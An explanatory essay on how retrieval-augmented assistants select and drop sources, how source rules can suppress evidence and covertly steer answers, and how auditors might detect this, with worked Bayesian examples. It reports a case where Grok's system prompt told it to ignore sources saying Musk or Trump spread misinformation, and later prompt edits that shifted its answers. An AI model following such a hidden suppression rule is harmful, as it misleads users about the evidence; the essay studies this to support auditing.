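# How source selection and suppression steer retrieval-augmented assistants, and how to detect it

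## How an assistant that searches before answering chooses its sources

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that fetches documents for a question and writes its answer from them. Examples include ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity, the AI answers in Google Search, and many private systems that search a company's files or a scientific archive. In its guide for website owners, Google presents the technique as a way to make AI answers more accurate and up to date. Because the model reasons from the text it receives as well as what it retains from training, anyone who decides which documents reach it can change its conclusion without changing how it reasons.

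In a hypothetical case, ten independent studies have tested whether a food additive causes migraine; six report harm and four do not. When a user asks an assistant whether the additive causes migraine, a *source rule* removes three of the six studies that report harm. A source rule is any instruction, list or setting that decides which documents an assistant may search, read, use or cite. The model then reads seven studies, most of which found no harm. It may summarise all seven accurately and cite a source for every sentence, but a reader who doesn't know that ten exist has no reason to suspect that any are missing. How much the studies should change the estimated probability of harm depends on how reliable they are.

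A rule like that can make a study go missing, but most other causes are innocent.

### From the question to a ranked list

An assistant that doesn't search can miss all ten studies. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands come to appear in AI answers, notes that a system may decide not to search, and this was common in the spring of 2025. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that 24% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o models and 34% of those from Google's Gemini had no logged page visit, although all the models were in search mode.

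When the model does search, it writes its own queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results and then send a narrower query. The best measurements come from *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), which sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small OpenAI model through its programming interface (API) and recorded the searches. The model wrote about four queries per question, kept 43% of the user's words, and added a brand the user had not mentioned to 28% of its queries. The queries also changed from run to run, with only 2.7% overlap between two runs on the same day.

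For the additive, searches for "migraine case-control study" and "safety approval" would probably return quite different pages, even if nobody intended the difference. A user's history can also affect the query. OpenAI explains that if someone has told ChatGPT they are vegan, a request for nearby restaurants may become a search for vegan ones. The provider, the company that builds and runs the model, can log all of this. Developers who use the API can usually see the queries, though OpenAI notes in its developer documentation that the record does not always include them. ChatGPT's ordinary users get citations and a Sources button that lists pages but not queries.

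The queries go to an *index*, a searchable record of pages that a search engine has already collected. Google doesn't guarantee that it will index any given page. Its crawler, the program that collects pages, skips pages that site owners have blocked it from and pages behind a login. Google also keeps one representative page from each group of near-duplicates and may leave out low-quality pages. For a page to appear in Google's AI features, its whole site must also be included in them under a setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. OpenAI likewise asks sites to admit its crawler. Site owners can check whether their own pages are indexed, but nobody outside the provider can list all the pages that the index lacks.

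The *candidate pool* is all the documents relevant to a question that the system could in principle reach, including those the provider could have indexed but chose not to. A migraine study whose publisher blocks every crawler is outside the pool, so it would be unfair for an auditor to blame the provider for its absence.

A system selects pages from its index by comparing them with the query. Keyword search looks for shared words. The other common method uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a query about headaches can find a paper that uses only the word "cephalalgia". Bratseth heads a company that sells search software, but the trade-off he describes in *How Perplexity beat Google on AI Search with Vespa.ai* applies generally. Embeddings capture meaning but lack precision, while keyword search works well for rare names. *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a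 research assistant for climate science, merges the top 50 candidates from each method and drops any document that is in neither list. The documents that a search returns are called the *retrieved set*.

A *ranker* scores documents against the query and sorts them. In *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment for AI search, a cheap keyword method finds candidates, and a slower model then scores each passage against the query. Perplexity, in a passage that Bratseth quotes, ranks in several such stages and saves its most powerful models for the end. Sorting removes nothing by itself. The trouble is that the model reads only from the top of the list, which the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) writes as

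(Y, C) = g(q, π(R)₁…ₖ, u, e, t, ε)

Here Y is the answer and C its citations. They depend on the query q, the first k items of the ranked list π(R), the user's circumstances u, the engine e, the time t and chance ε. A study at position k + 1 is not among these inputs, so it has no effect on the answer unless the model remembers it from training.

An outsider cannot reconstruct this ranking with an ordinary search engine. In tests by Chen and Koudas, 97% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. The API gave them the order of the pages, but they could explain little of that order from the text and attributed the rest to signals they could not observe.

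### From the list to the answer

*Filters* remove documents by rule, before or after ranking. Some guard against spam or stale pages, and others are simple lists. For example, OpenAI lets operators (companies or people who build products on a provider's model) allow or block up to 100 web domains, and Anthropic's *Web search tool* accepts similar lists. *CMIP-Forge* lets the model filter by year, journal and quality tier as it searches, and exclude single papers by DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication. An exclusion list of three DOIs would produce exactly the migraine case. The user would see the remaining documents but not the list.

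The retrieved documents go into the *context*, the text the model is given when it writes the answer, but some may be left out or shortened. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that builders remove duplicates, cover different aspects of the question and prefer recent or specialist sources. If the studies that report harm were the oldest, a preference for recent work would remove some of them, even if no one meant to influence answers about migraine. Length limits also exclude material. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 five results per search and at most 10,000 characters of each page, so the model didn't receive findings that came later in a long paper.

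Results dropped at this stage are hard to detect from outside. With newer versions of Anthropic's search tool, Claude models can write and run code that filters results before they reach the context. The developer can read each result's address and title, but its text is encrypted, and an optional setting omits some of the result records from the response. An experimenter or operator who supplies the search tool can detect dropped results more easily. Selvam and Ghosh, for example, archived every request and every result.

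The context also holds the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. It could include an instruction to skip certain sources, and users often have no way to read it. Anthropic's *System prompts* reproduces the core prompt for some chats with web search off, but the company does not publish the versions it uses with search on. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the published text also omits the tool descriptions that the model receives.

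Many assistants go through these steps several times for one question. *Agentic-R* (2026) defines a loop in which the model identifies what information is still missing, writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and repeats until it has enough. A source missing from an early search can therefore keep related sources out of later ones. Chen and Koudas saw ChatGPT search again for companies that had appeared in the first round. Similarly, if the first results omit a report of harm, the model may never search for the researchers who made it.

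Finally, the model writes its answer and links to or names some of its sources, which form the *cited set*. In Chen and Koudas's tests, the model consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its own list and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20, and all 22,315 cited addresses came from its own searches. The tests used a small model and commercial questions, and the API may not behave like the ChatGPT app, so the figures could well differ for a medical question in the app.

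Many pages that an assistant retrieves but doesn't cite would have served equally well. Selvam and Ghosh had a second model check retrieved documents against the facts a good answer needed, and it found a supporting passage in 76% of them. Searches returned a median of 12 documents per question, and answers cited a median of six. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the page or the system.

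A citation is also a poor measure of influence. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, counted about seven citations per question from ChatGPT and 16 from Perplexity, yet ChatGPT's answers followed their cited pages much more closely. Their score is based mainly on shared wording and on where and how often a page comes up in the answer, so it cannot show that the page influenced the answer. Some of an answer may come from no page at all. When ChatGPT brought up a brand that the question had not named, Chen and Koudas found no cited page naming that brand in 46% of cases. A model trained on the migraine literature might likewise include a study that a filter had removed from its search results, so source rules may not fully keep that study out of the answer.

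Everyone can see the cited set. For the retrieved set, OpenAI offers developers a field that it describes as the complete list of addresses the model consulted. Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations in 2025 pointed to pages missing from its search log, which suggested that OpenAI was trimming the logs or that the model was linking from memory. Chen and Koudas found almost no such citations in 2026. That is an improvement, but a list that contains every cited page can still omit pages the model read but did not cite, which are the ones an auditor looking for missing evidence most needs to see.

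### Omission, suppression and steering

An *omission* is the absence of relevant evidence from an answer, whatever the cause. Every step of the pipeline produces omissions, so an auditor can conclude little from finding one. *Suppression* is an omission caused by a rule that targets a source or what it says, rather than its relevance or quality. *Steering* means shifting an assistant's conclusions in a chosen direction, and it is *hidden* when nobody tells the users.

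A spam filter is a source rule that removes many pages. If it responds to copied text or stuffed keywords, it removes pages for their quality, which isn't suppression even when the filter makes mistakes. Suppose it discards one of the migraine studies because the journal's website looks poorly made. The answer is worse, but nobody set out to exclude the study. It is suppression if somebody has trained the filter to class complaints about the additive as spam, so an auditor has to check what the filter responds to rather than rely on its name.

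A list that blocks one newspaper is harder to classify. Because it names a source, the block is probably suppression whenever the newspaper had something relevant to contribute. But an operator might hold every newspaper to the same accuracy standard and find that one fails. The list entry looks the same in both cases, and only the operator's treatment of other newspapers can distinguish them. A block also doesn't have to be steering. An operator in a licensing dispute may block the newspaper without caring how the answers change. That isn't steering under the definition above, because nobody chose a direction, though the answers could still shift in one direction if the newspaper's coverage leans one way.

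An instruction to ignore pages critical of the owner is a much clearer case. It excludes pages because of what they say and makes answers about the owner more favorable, so it is both suppression and steering. It would still be steering if a shop disclosed that its product assistant works this way. Such an instruction is also hard to detect in a search log, because the critical pages may be retrieved and included in the context, even ranked at the top, and the model leaves them out only when it writes the answer.

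The facts given so far about the migraine case do not show whether the three studies were filtered out for quality or suppressed. A rule that excludes studies with fewer than 100 patients might remove exactly those three, which would be a quality filter. If all three appeared in one journal, and the operator blocked that journal at the manufacturer's request, their removal would be suppression. The model reads the same seven studies either way and has the same grounds for its answer. Someone who wants to suppress the three studies can also do so with the size rule, by looking up how many patients each study had and setting a minimum that excludes them.

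## Working out how far a source filter can shift a conclusion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can measure how far the three missing migraine studies move a careful reader. Suppose the reader, in this case the model, starts with a probability of 0.5 that the additive is harmful. Each study reports harm with probability 0.7 if the additive is harmful and 0.3 if it is not, and the ten studies are independent. These figures are illustrative, and a language model doesn't run this calculation when it writes an answer, but the calculation shows how far a filter can shift the conclusion of a reader who makes no mistakes.

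### The arithmetic of three missing studies

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1. Each study that reports harm multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each study that finds no harm multiplies them by 3/7. One study of each kind cancels out, so only the difference between the two counts matters:

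odds of harm = (7/3)^(h − n)

Here h is the number of studies that report harm and n the number that don't. With all ten studies, h is 6 and n is 4, so the odds of harm are (7/3)² = 49/9 and the probability is 49/58, or about 0.84. Without three of the harm reports, h is 3, the odds are 3/7 and the probability is exactly 0.30. Removing those three reports moves the reader from "probably harmful" to "probably safe", even though the reader applies the same valid rule both times.

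| Harm reports removed | Studies left (harm / no harm) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 / 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 5 / 4 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 4 / 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 / 4 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 2 / 4 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 / 4 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0 / 4 | 0.03 |

The effect of removing studies depends on how divided the evidence was and how strong each study is as evidence. If nine of the ten studies had reported harm, removing three of those would lower the probability only from 0.999 to 0.986. With the original split, but with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.7 and 0.3, removing three would lower it from 0.99 to 0.10. With 0.6 and 0.4, it would fall from 0.69 to 0.40.

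Accidents can produce the same list. If a system loses three of the ten studies at random, all three will be harm reports one time in six, and the reader will again end at 0.30. Otherwise, the probability will be at least 0.70.

### If the reader knows about the filter

Now suppose the reader learns that ten studies exist and that the filter removes only harm reports. Seven have arrived, so the other three must have reported harm. The count is six to four again and the probability is back to 0.84, although the reader has never opened the missing studies. (Real studies differ in size and quality, so knowing only which way a study came out would recover less than this.)

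A reader given a vaguer warning can correct for less of the filter's effect. Suppose the reader knows that the filter removes half of all harm reports, but doesn't know how many studies exist. If the additive is harmful, 70 of every 100 studies report harm, and the filter leaves 35 of those along with the 30 that found no harm. The chance that a visible study reports harm is then 35/65, or 7/13. If the additive is harmless, the filter leaves 15 harm reports along with 70 studies that found no harm, so the chance is 15/85, or 3/17.

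A visible harm report therefore multiplies the odds by (7/13)/(3/17), about 3.05, where it used to multiply them by 2.33. It counts for more because it got past a filter that was against it. A visible no-harm study multiplies them by (6/13)/(14/17), about 0.56, where it used to be 0.43. With three of the first and four of the second,

odds of harm = 3.05³ × 0.56⁴ ≈ 2.8

which is a probability of about 0.74.

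This assumes the number of visible studies is uninformative, which wouldn't be quite true in practice. The filter removes 35 studies in 100 if the additive is harmful and only 15 if it isn't, so an unexpectedly short list would be weak evidence of harm. A reader who knew the total was exactly ten would be back at 0.84.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have studied readers like this since the early 1980s, in models called disclosure games. One side holds facts and chooses which to reveal but cannot lie, and the other draws conclusions from both what is revealed and what is left out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses the example of a monopolist who sells apples in boxes that hold up to 100. If the label gives no number, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples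 would have written "at least three". By the same logic, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Anticipating this, the seller does best to print the true number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal any of them. If the buyer is rational, the salesman gains nothing by concealing data. He can always disclose everything, so whatever report he chooses must leave the buyer thinking at least as well of the product as full disclosure would. But averaged over all possible cases, a rational buyer's estimates must match those that full disclosure would produce. Since the estimates are never lower than the full-disclosure ones and equal them on average, they can never be higher either.

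This result rests on strong assumptions. If they held for source filters, there would be little to worry about. Grossman's buyers can check any claim for free after the sale, and they know that the seller knows how many apples are in the box. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A reader who knows that ten studies exist can do this. Milgrom suggests modelling a salesman's ability to conceal things by making N a random number that nobody can verify, but does not explore that case. The reader who ended at 0.74 was in roughly that position, but also knew exactly how the filter worked.

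Milgrom works out what happens when the buyer can take in only k of the N facts. The salesman shows the k most favorable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. An assistant with limited room in its context is in a position much like the buyer's. Suppose the additive's manufacturer could choose which studies fill a context that holds seven. It would pick all four that found no harm and three of the six that found harm. Those are the same seven studies the model read in the migraine case, so the manufacturer could produce that selection without a block list. A reader who understood how the manufacturer chose would still arrive at 0.84.

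Even a reader who fully knows the rule can be swayed by it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) considers a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a case (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) and must by law report whatever the investigation finds. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. In those cases the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation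 to get convictions.

The prosecutor gains because the judge has to choose between two actions. The prosecutor cannot change the judge's average belief. A belief of 0.5 in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40% still averages 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule places no other limit on someone who openly designs the evidence another person sees.

A hidden filter isn't subject even to that limit. In a hypothetical set of many additives, half are harmful and each has ten studies. A filter removes three reports of harm from each additive's studies, or all of them if there are fewer than three. Readers unaware of the filter will put the average probability of harm at about 0.32 instead of the true 0.50. They will rate 65% of the harmful additives as more likely harmful than not, compared with 85% for readers who see all the evidence.

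Like the prosecutor, an operator who sets a source rule commits to it in advance, without knowing which questions will come. Publishing the rule would let readers correct their average belief, but the rule could still tip close decisions.

### A propagandist who shares only real studies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models readers who suspect nothing, unlike the readers in disclosure games, who suspect everything they aren't shown. The tobacco industry's campaign of the 1950s, documented by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, inspired the model. In 1954 the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet that emphasized favorable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers.

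In the model, everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, for example 55% of the time, but nobody knows that at the start. Scientists who favor B keep testing it, share their results with their neighbors in a network and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers run no tests. They begin skeptical of B, listen to some of the scientists and update in the same way. A propagandist reads every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to make B look worse than A. The propagandist does not fabricate results or influence the scientists.

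Across many settings of the model, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policy makers came close to certainty in the false view. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war. In each round, on average, a policy maker's belief in B goes from B_t to

B_(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B_t

where Y_S, the pull of the scientists, is always greater than 1 and Y_P, the pull of the propagandist, is always less than 1. If the product is below 1, the propagandist is winning, and a long scientific debate makes the public's beliefs worse.

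The propagandist relies on studies that come out wrong by chance, and the model's formula gives the share that do. If B's true success rate is 55%, about 26% of ten-trial studies make B look worse than A. The share falls to about 13% with 100 trials and below one in a thousand with 1,000 trials. So the strategy works best when effects and studies are small. It also works better when policy makers consult few scientists. More research doesn't necessarily help, because if a policy maker still listens to the same few scientists, a larger field mostly gives the propagandist more studies to choose from. Much the same should hold for an assistant that reads a fixed number of pages from a growing literature.

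Selecting other people's results often worked better for the propagandist than producing new ones. In a second version of the model, the propagandist ran honest experiments and published only the convenient results. The best approach was to split the work into the smallest studies possible. A thousand single-trial studies would yield about 450 failures that the propagandist could publish, while one study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly support B and leave nothing to share. Sharing what independent scientists have already published avoids the cost of running experiments and the suspicion about who paid for them.

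The model is an imperfect guide to source filters for two reasons. First, policy makers count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the pattern was similar but the propagandist had less influence, especially over policy makers who consulted many scientists. Second, the propagandist can add to what policy makers hear but cannot block the scientists' own reports. Someone who controls a source filter can do both, and so should find it easier to shift a conclusion.

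A variant in which policy makers get all their information from one journalist is closer to an assistant. The journalist is "fair" and reports one result in favor of each action every round. Policy makers still moved toward the truth, because the results in favor of B were on average a little stronger, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything. Fairness never improved their beliefs, even compared with reporting two results at random. It would do worse for the additive, because if studies find only "harm" or "no harm" and the assistant always shows equal numbers of each, the reader's belief stays at 0.5 however many studies there are. Requiring balance can therefore slant an answer whenever the evidence is lopsided.

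### How well people correct for missing evidence

The two bodies of theory make different assumptions about the reader. Milgrom's buyers assume the worst about anything hidden, while the policy makers in the propaganda model take what they receive at face value. Which is closer to how people behave?

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran an experiment at the University of Bonn in which a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, and added others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start. Someone who guessed "above 100" could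 therefore work out that every missing number was 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. A control group saw the same numbers plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing one, so both groups had the same information.

In one task, the six numbers averaged 110. Participants who guessed "high" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, and two low numbers stayed hidden. Counting each hidden number as 70 gives an average of 110, while averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. The control group's median answer was 110 and the other group's was 120.

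To compare tasks, Enke used a scale on which 0 means full correction and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers. Selection raised the score by 0.4 to 0.6 on average, but hardly any participants consistently corrected halfway. Slightly more than half followed a consistent approach, and 87% of those either corrected perfectly or didn't correct at all.

Arithmetic wasn't the main cause of the mistake. When Enke asked directly for the average of numbers known to be above or below 100, almost 80% of participants got it right. In another version the hidden numbers were a random selection, so participants had no slant to undo and only had to fill the gaps with 100. Many still averaged only the numbers they could see. Neglect rose when the visible numbers were harder to add up, although the hidden ones were just as easy to infer. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers that weren't shown cut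 the median score from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Enke concludes that many people never thought of the missing numbers. Feedback on six earlier tasks made no visible difference.

These participants had been told how many numbers there were, how the source chose among them, and what the hidden ones must be worth on average. Someone reading an assistant's answer typically knows none of this, so the experiment probably understates the problem with hidden filters, though judging abstract numbers is very different from judging a health question.

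In Enke's experiment, a computer selected the information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, put people on both sides of a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information because they expected this to benefit them, and their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. This directly contradicts the prediction that senders gain nothing by hiding information. The role of feedback matters here because someone who asks an assistant about migraine rarely finds out later what the answer left out.

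In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) also found strong neglect in an investment game in which people learned from others' outcomes. The neglect was worse when the others were more sophisticated, and milder when people's information was more closely correlated.

### What a capable model would need to know

These findings come from studying people, and a strong model may well be better than Enke's participants at remembering that unseen evidence exists. It can certainly do the arithmetic. But the participants who corrected perfectly had been given the facts they needed, whereas the model has to find them, and the filter may block them.

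The model would first need evidence that studies are missing, because seven studies of a food additive look like an ordinary literature. Its training data might have included the three that were filtered out, if they are old enough and well enough known. One of the seven might cite them, or a review article might mention that there are ten. A crude filter can fail in any of these ways, and a model that can run more searches might follow up on such clues. A more careful filter would also remove the review article and filter the results of any follow-up searches.

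The right answer depends on why the three studies are missing as well as on the total. It is 0.84 if they reported harm and 0.03 if they all found no harm. If the system lost them at random, their absence carries no information and 0.30 is correct. Suppose that, before seeing any results, the model assigns equal probability to a random loss of three studies and a filter that removes three harm reports. Applying Bayes' rule across both possibilities then gives about 0.53. That figure fairly summarizes the model's information, but it would be of little use to someone deciding whether to avoid the additive.

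A general warning has the same limits. An operator could add the equivalent of Enke's hint to the system prompt, telling the model to consider what its search might have left out. The hint helped people who already had the numbers but weren't thinking about them. A model without the numbers would become more suspicious, and could say so in its answer, but it couldn't calculate the 0.84. It also shouldn't assume the worst, as a buyer does in a disclosure game, because nearly every search has innocent gaps. A model that treated each gap as a hidden harm report would answer 0.84 in cases where 0.30 was right.

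Weatherall and colleagues consider similar defenses for policy makers. Gathering evidence from as many scientists as possible helps, and it may also expose a biased source, whose results will look statistically different from everyone else's. They also suggest that readers might change their updating rule to allow for filtered evidence, but they note that O'Connor and Weatherall had earlier found that some sensible-looking rules of this kind leave groups permanently polarized. For an assistant, gathering evidence more widely would mean using a second search engine or database that the same filter doesn't control. If one tool returns ten studies and the other returns only seven of them, the model can read the missing three instead of guessing what they found.

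Sometimes the operator writes the rule into the system prompt, so the model has access to it. If the studies it is told to ignore are also in the context, the model can count them and has enough information to reach 0.84. But if it follows the instruction, the user will read filtered evidence without knowing it.

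## Listing the rules that decide which sources may be used

An auditor who obtains the system prompt can read any source rules in it, but many are kept elsewhere. A publisher may have blocked the crawler, a court may have ordered a search engine to drop a link, or an operator may have entered a web address in a settings field, and none of this would appear in the model's input. So an auditor who wants to explain why three migraine studies are missing needs a list of the rules that could have removed them.

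| Rule | Who sets it | Where it acts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt instruction | Provider or operator | When the model searches, reads or writes | The prompt, if the provider publishes it or a user extracts it |
| Allowed or blocked domains | Operator | Search results | The operator's settings and requests |
| Publisher licence | Provider and publisher | Access to text, and possibly ranking and display | Announcements of deals; the terms are usually private |
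| Crawler block | Publisher | Before indexing | Often a public file on the publisher's site |
| Legal removal | Court, regulator or rights holder | Index or search results, sometimes in one country only | Sometimes a notice or a public report |
| State censorship | Government | Any step, from publication to the model's answer | Differences between countries, languages or search engines |
| Safety or quality filter | Provider or search company | Index, ranking or context | Usually a general policy without a list of pages |

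A system prompt can influence whether a model searches at all. Anthropic tells developers they can use it to make Claude search more readily or answer directly more often. An operator who told a model to answer questions about the additive from memory would keep all ten studies out of the model's context without naming any of them.

### The Grok instruction of February 2025

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released its Grok 3 model in February 2025. Within days, users were sharing conversations in which it named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation. On February 23, users reported a change to Grok's search instructions, according to the dated updates in The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). An X user known as Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots of the system prompt, and VentureBeat quoted its instruction to "ignore all sources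 that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

The line would exclude a careful investigation along with an anonymous rant, and keep a page that defended either man, regardless of accuracy. In the migraine example, the equivalent would be removing all six reports of harm, which lowers an unsuspecting reader's estimate from 0.84 to 0.03. Grok didn't follow the instruction that thoroughly. Walls still got it to criticize both men, perhaps because it had learned the same criticisms in training.

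Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, soon confirmed that the line was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes his explanation that an employee had added the line because they thought it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He said xAI removed the line after users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved "at any point". He also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

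A former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. The Decoder reported that a review had taken place but missed the change before a larger update went live. The public evidence shows that one employee could add a rule that shielded the company's owner and that users caught it before the company did, but not whether anyone senior wanted the rule.

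Babuschkin presented the episode as a success for openness because users could read the prompt. But the same prompt told Grok never to display it, which he said was only to keep it from appearing in ordinary answers. xAI did not promise to publish all its system prompts until May 2025. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* explains that by then another unauthorized change had led Grok to make claims about "white genocide". In February, detection had depended on a user looking for the prompt and on xAI not having tried hard to protect it.

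By April 13, Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, and instead replied that the largest source was hard to identify. The Decoder got the same reply from two versions of Grok and with differently worded questions, and inferred that xAI had made the change on purpose. That may well be right, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether xAI had changed a source rule, the model's training or something else.

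### What Grok's prompts say about the media

In early July 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). This was broader than a prompt from two months earlier, which had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media".

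This instruction can change a conclusion without removing any documents, because it tells the model to give some of them less weight. Suppose the reader of the ten migraine studies counts three of the six harm reports at half strength, so that two of them move the odds as far as one ordinary report. The reader's probability of harm then falls from 0.84 to 0.60. Taken literally, the instruction covers only opinions, so a newspaper's account of what a study found should keep its full weight. To follow it, the model has to separate facts from opinions.

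The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper tried to measure the effect of Grok's changing system prompts. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions through its API, each time with a system prompt that xAI had used. By the July 11 prompt, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

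Asking the same questions with different prompts is a good way to show that the prompt matters. But xAI had changed several lines at once, including one that encouraged "politically incorrect" answers, so the result can't be attributed to the line about the media. Isolating that line's effect would require removing it and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that after Grok produced antisemitic posts in July, xAI revised its prompts to assume bias on X as well as in the media. An unofficial copy of a later prompt, *Grok 4.1*, still has the July line about media viewpoints. The line just before it tells Grok to find sources that represent all parties to a controversy. Together, the two lines instruct Grok to search widely and then give less weight to some of what it finds.

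Grok's current instructions are harder to determine. xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, but as of September 2026 it had not updated them since November 18, 2025, though it had updated other projects there in September. Either the prompts had not changed for about ten months or xAI had stopped publishing the changes. The published prompts were incomplete even when they were newer. In July 2025, Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts had never appeared in them, and he recommended updating them automatically instead of manually.

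Even so, xAI had published more than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems.

### Domain filters and what users see of them

An operator can exclude a website without writing any instruction to the model. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, illustrates its domain filter with a question about semaglutide, a diabetes drug. The sample request allows five health sites, including the World Health Organization and PubMed, an index of medical research. It also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. The blocked list is redundant because the allowed list already excludes every other site, including any newspaper that has investigated the drug's manufacturer. An allowed list can be short and look harmless, but it usually excludes far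 more than a blocked list does.

Anthropic accepts an allowed list or a blocked list, but not both in one request. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains, and an entry for web search can include a path. An operator could therefore block one section of a newspaper or even a single article. The separate tool that opens a page at a known address matches only whole domains, so an article blocked from search could still reach the model through that tool.

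The software project TanStack documents a limit of 20 entries for Perplexity's search tool, again either all allowed or all blocked. An entry can be a site, a path or a top-level domain such as ".gov", so one entry could cover every site with that ending.

These filters may not always work. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked sites still turned up in 13 of 213 cases. Another participant suggested that OpenAI might apply the filter after retrieval or compare site names inconsistently. One developer's count is weak evidence of the general failure rate, but it means an auditor who sees a site in the results can't be certain that nobody blocked it.

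By default, users can't see the domain filters an operator has set. OpenAI requires operators to display citations as prominent, clickable links, but its paragraph on domain filters doesn't require them to tell users that a filter is on. Anthropic's pages on web search and its domain filters don't mention notifying users either. Operators can add a notice, but without one, someone who asks about semaglutide gets an answer with respectable links and no indication that the assistant could search only five sites.

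Response logs may not help much. OpenAI's list of consulted addresses would not show pages that a filter excluded. When a search on Anthropic's tool matches nothing, the developer gets an empty list and no error, so the log would probably look the same whether a filter had removed every match or nobody had written about the subject. An auditor should therefore ask the operator for the requests as well as the responses, because the requests contain the domain lists. For Claude, the auditor should also ask about organization-wide settings, which may not appear in an individual request.

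### Licences and crawler blocks

Publishers also set rules, many of them through a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which parts of a site to stay out of. Anyone can read the file, so its rules are the easiest in the table to detect, but crawlers can ignore them. Other publishers license their articles to AI companies, which might make those articles more likely to be selected.

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It chose 20 publishers, including some that blocked AI crawlers, some that allowed them, some that had deals with AI companies and some that were suing AI companies. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles per publisher and asked each tool for the headline, publisher,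 date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

Several tools seemed to bypass the crawler blocks. Licensing deals did not guarantee accurate citations, and the tools sometimes invented links or cited copies of an article on other sites. Those copies complicate an audit, because an article may be in the candidate pool even if its publisher's robots.txt file asks every crawler not to collect it.

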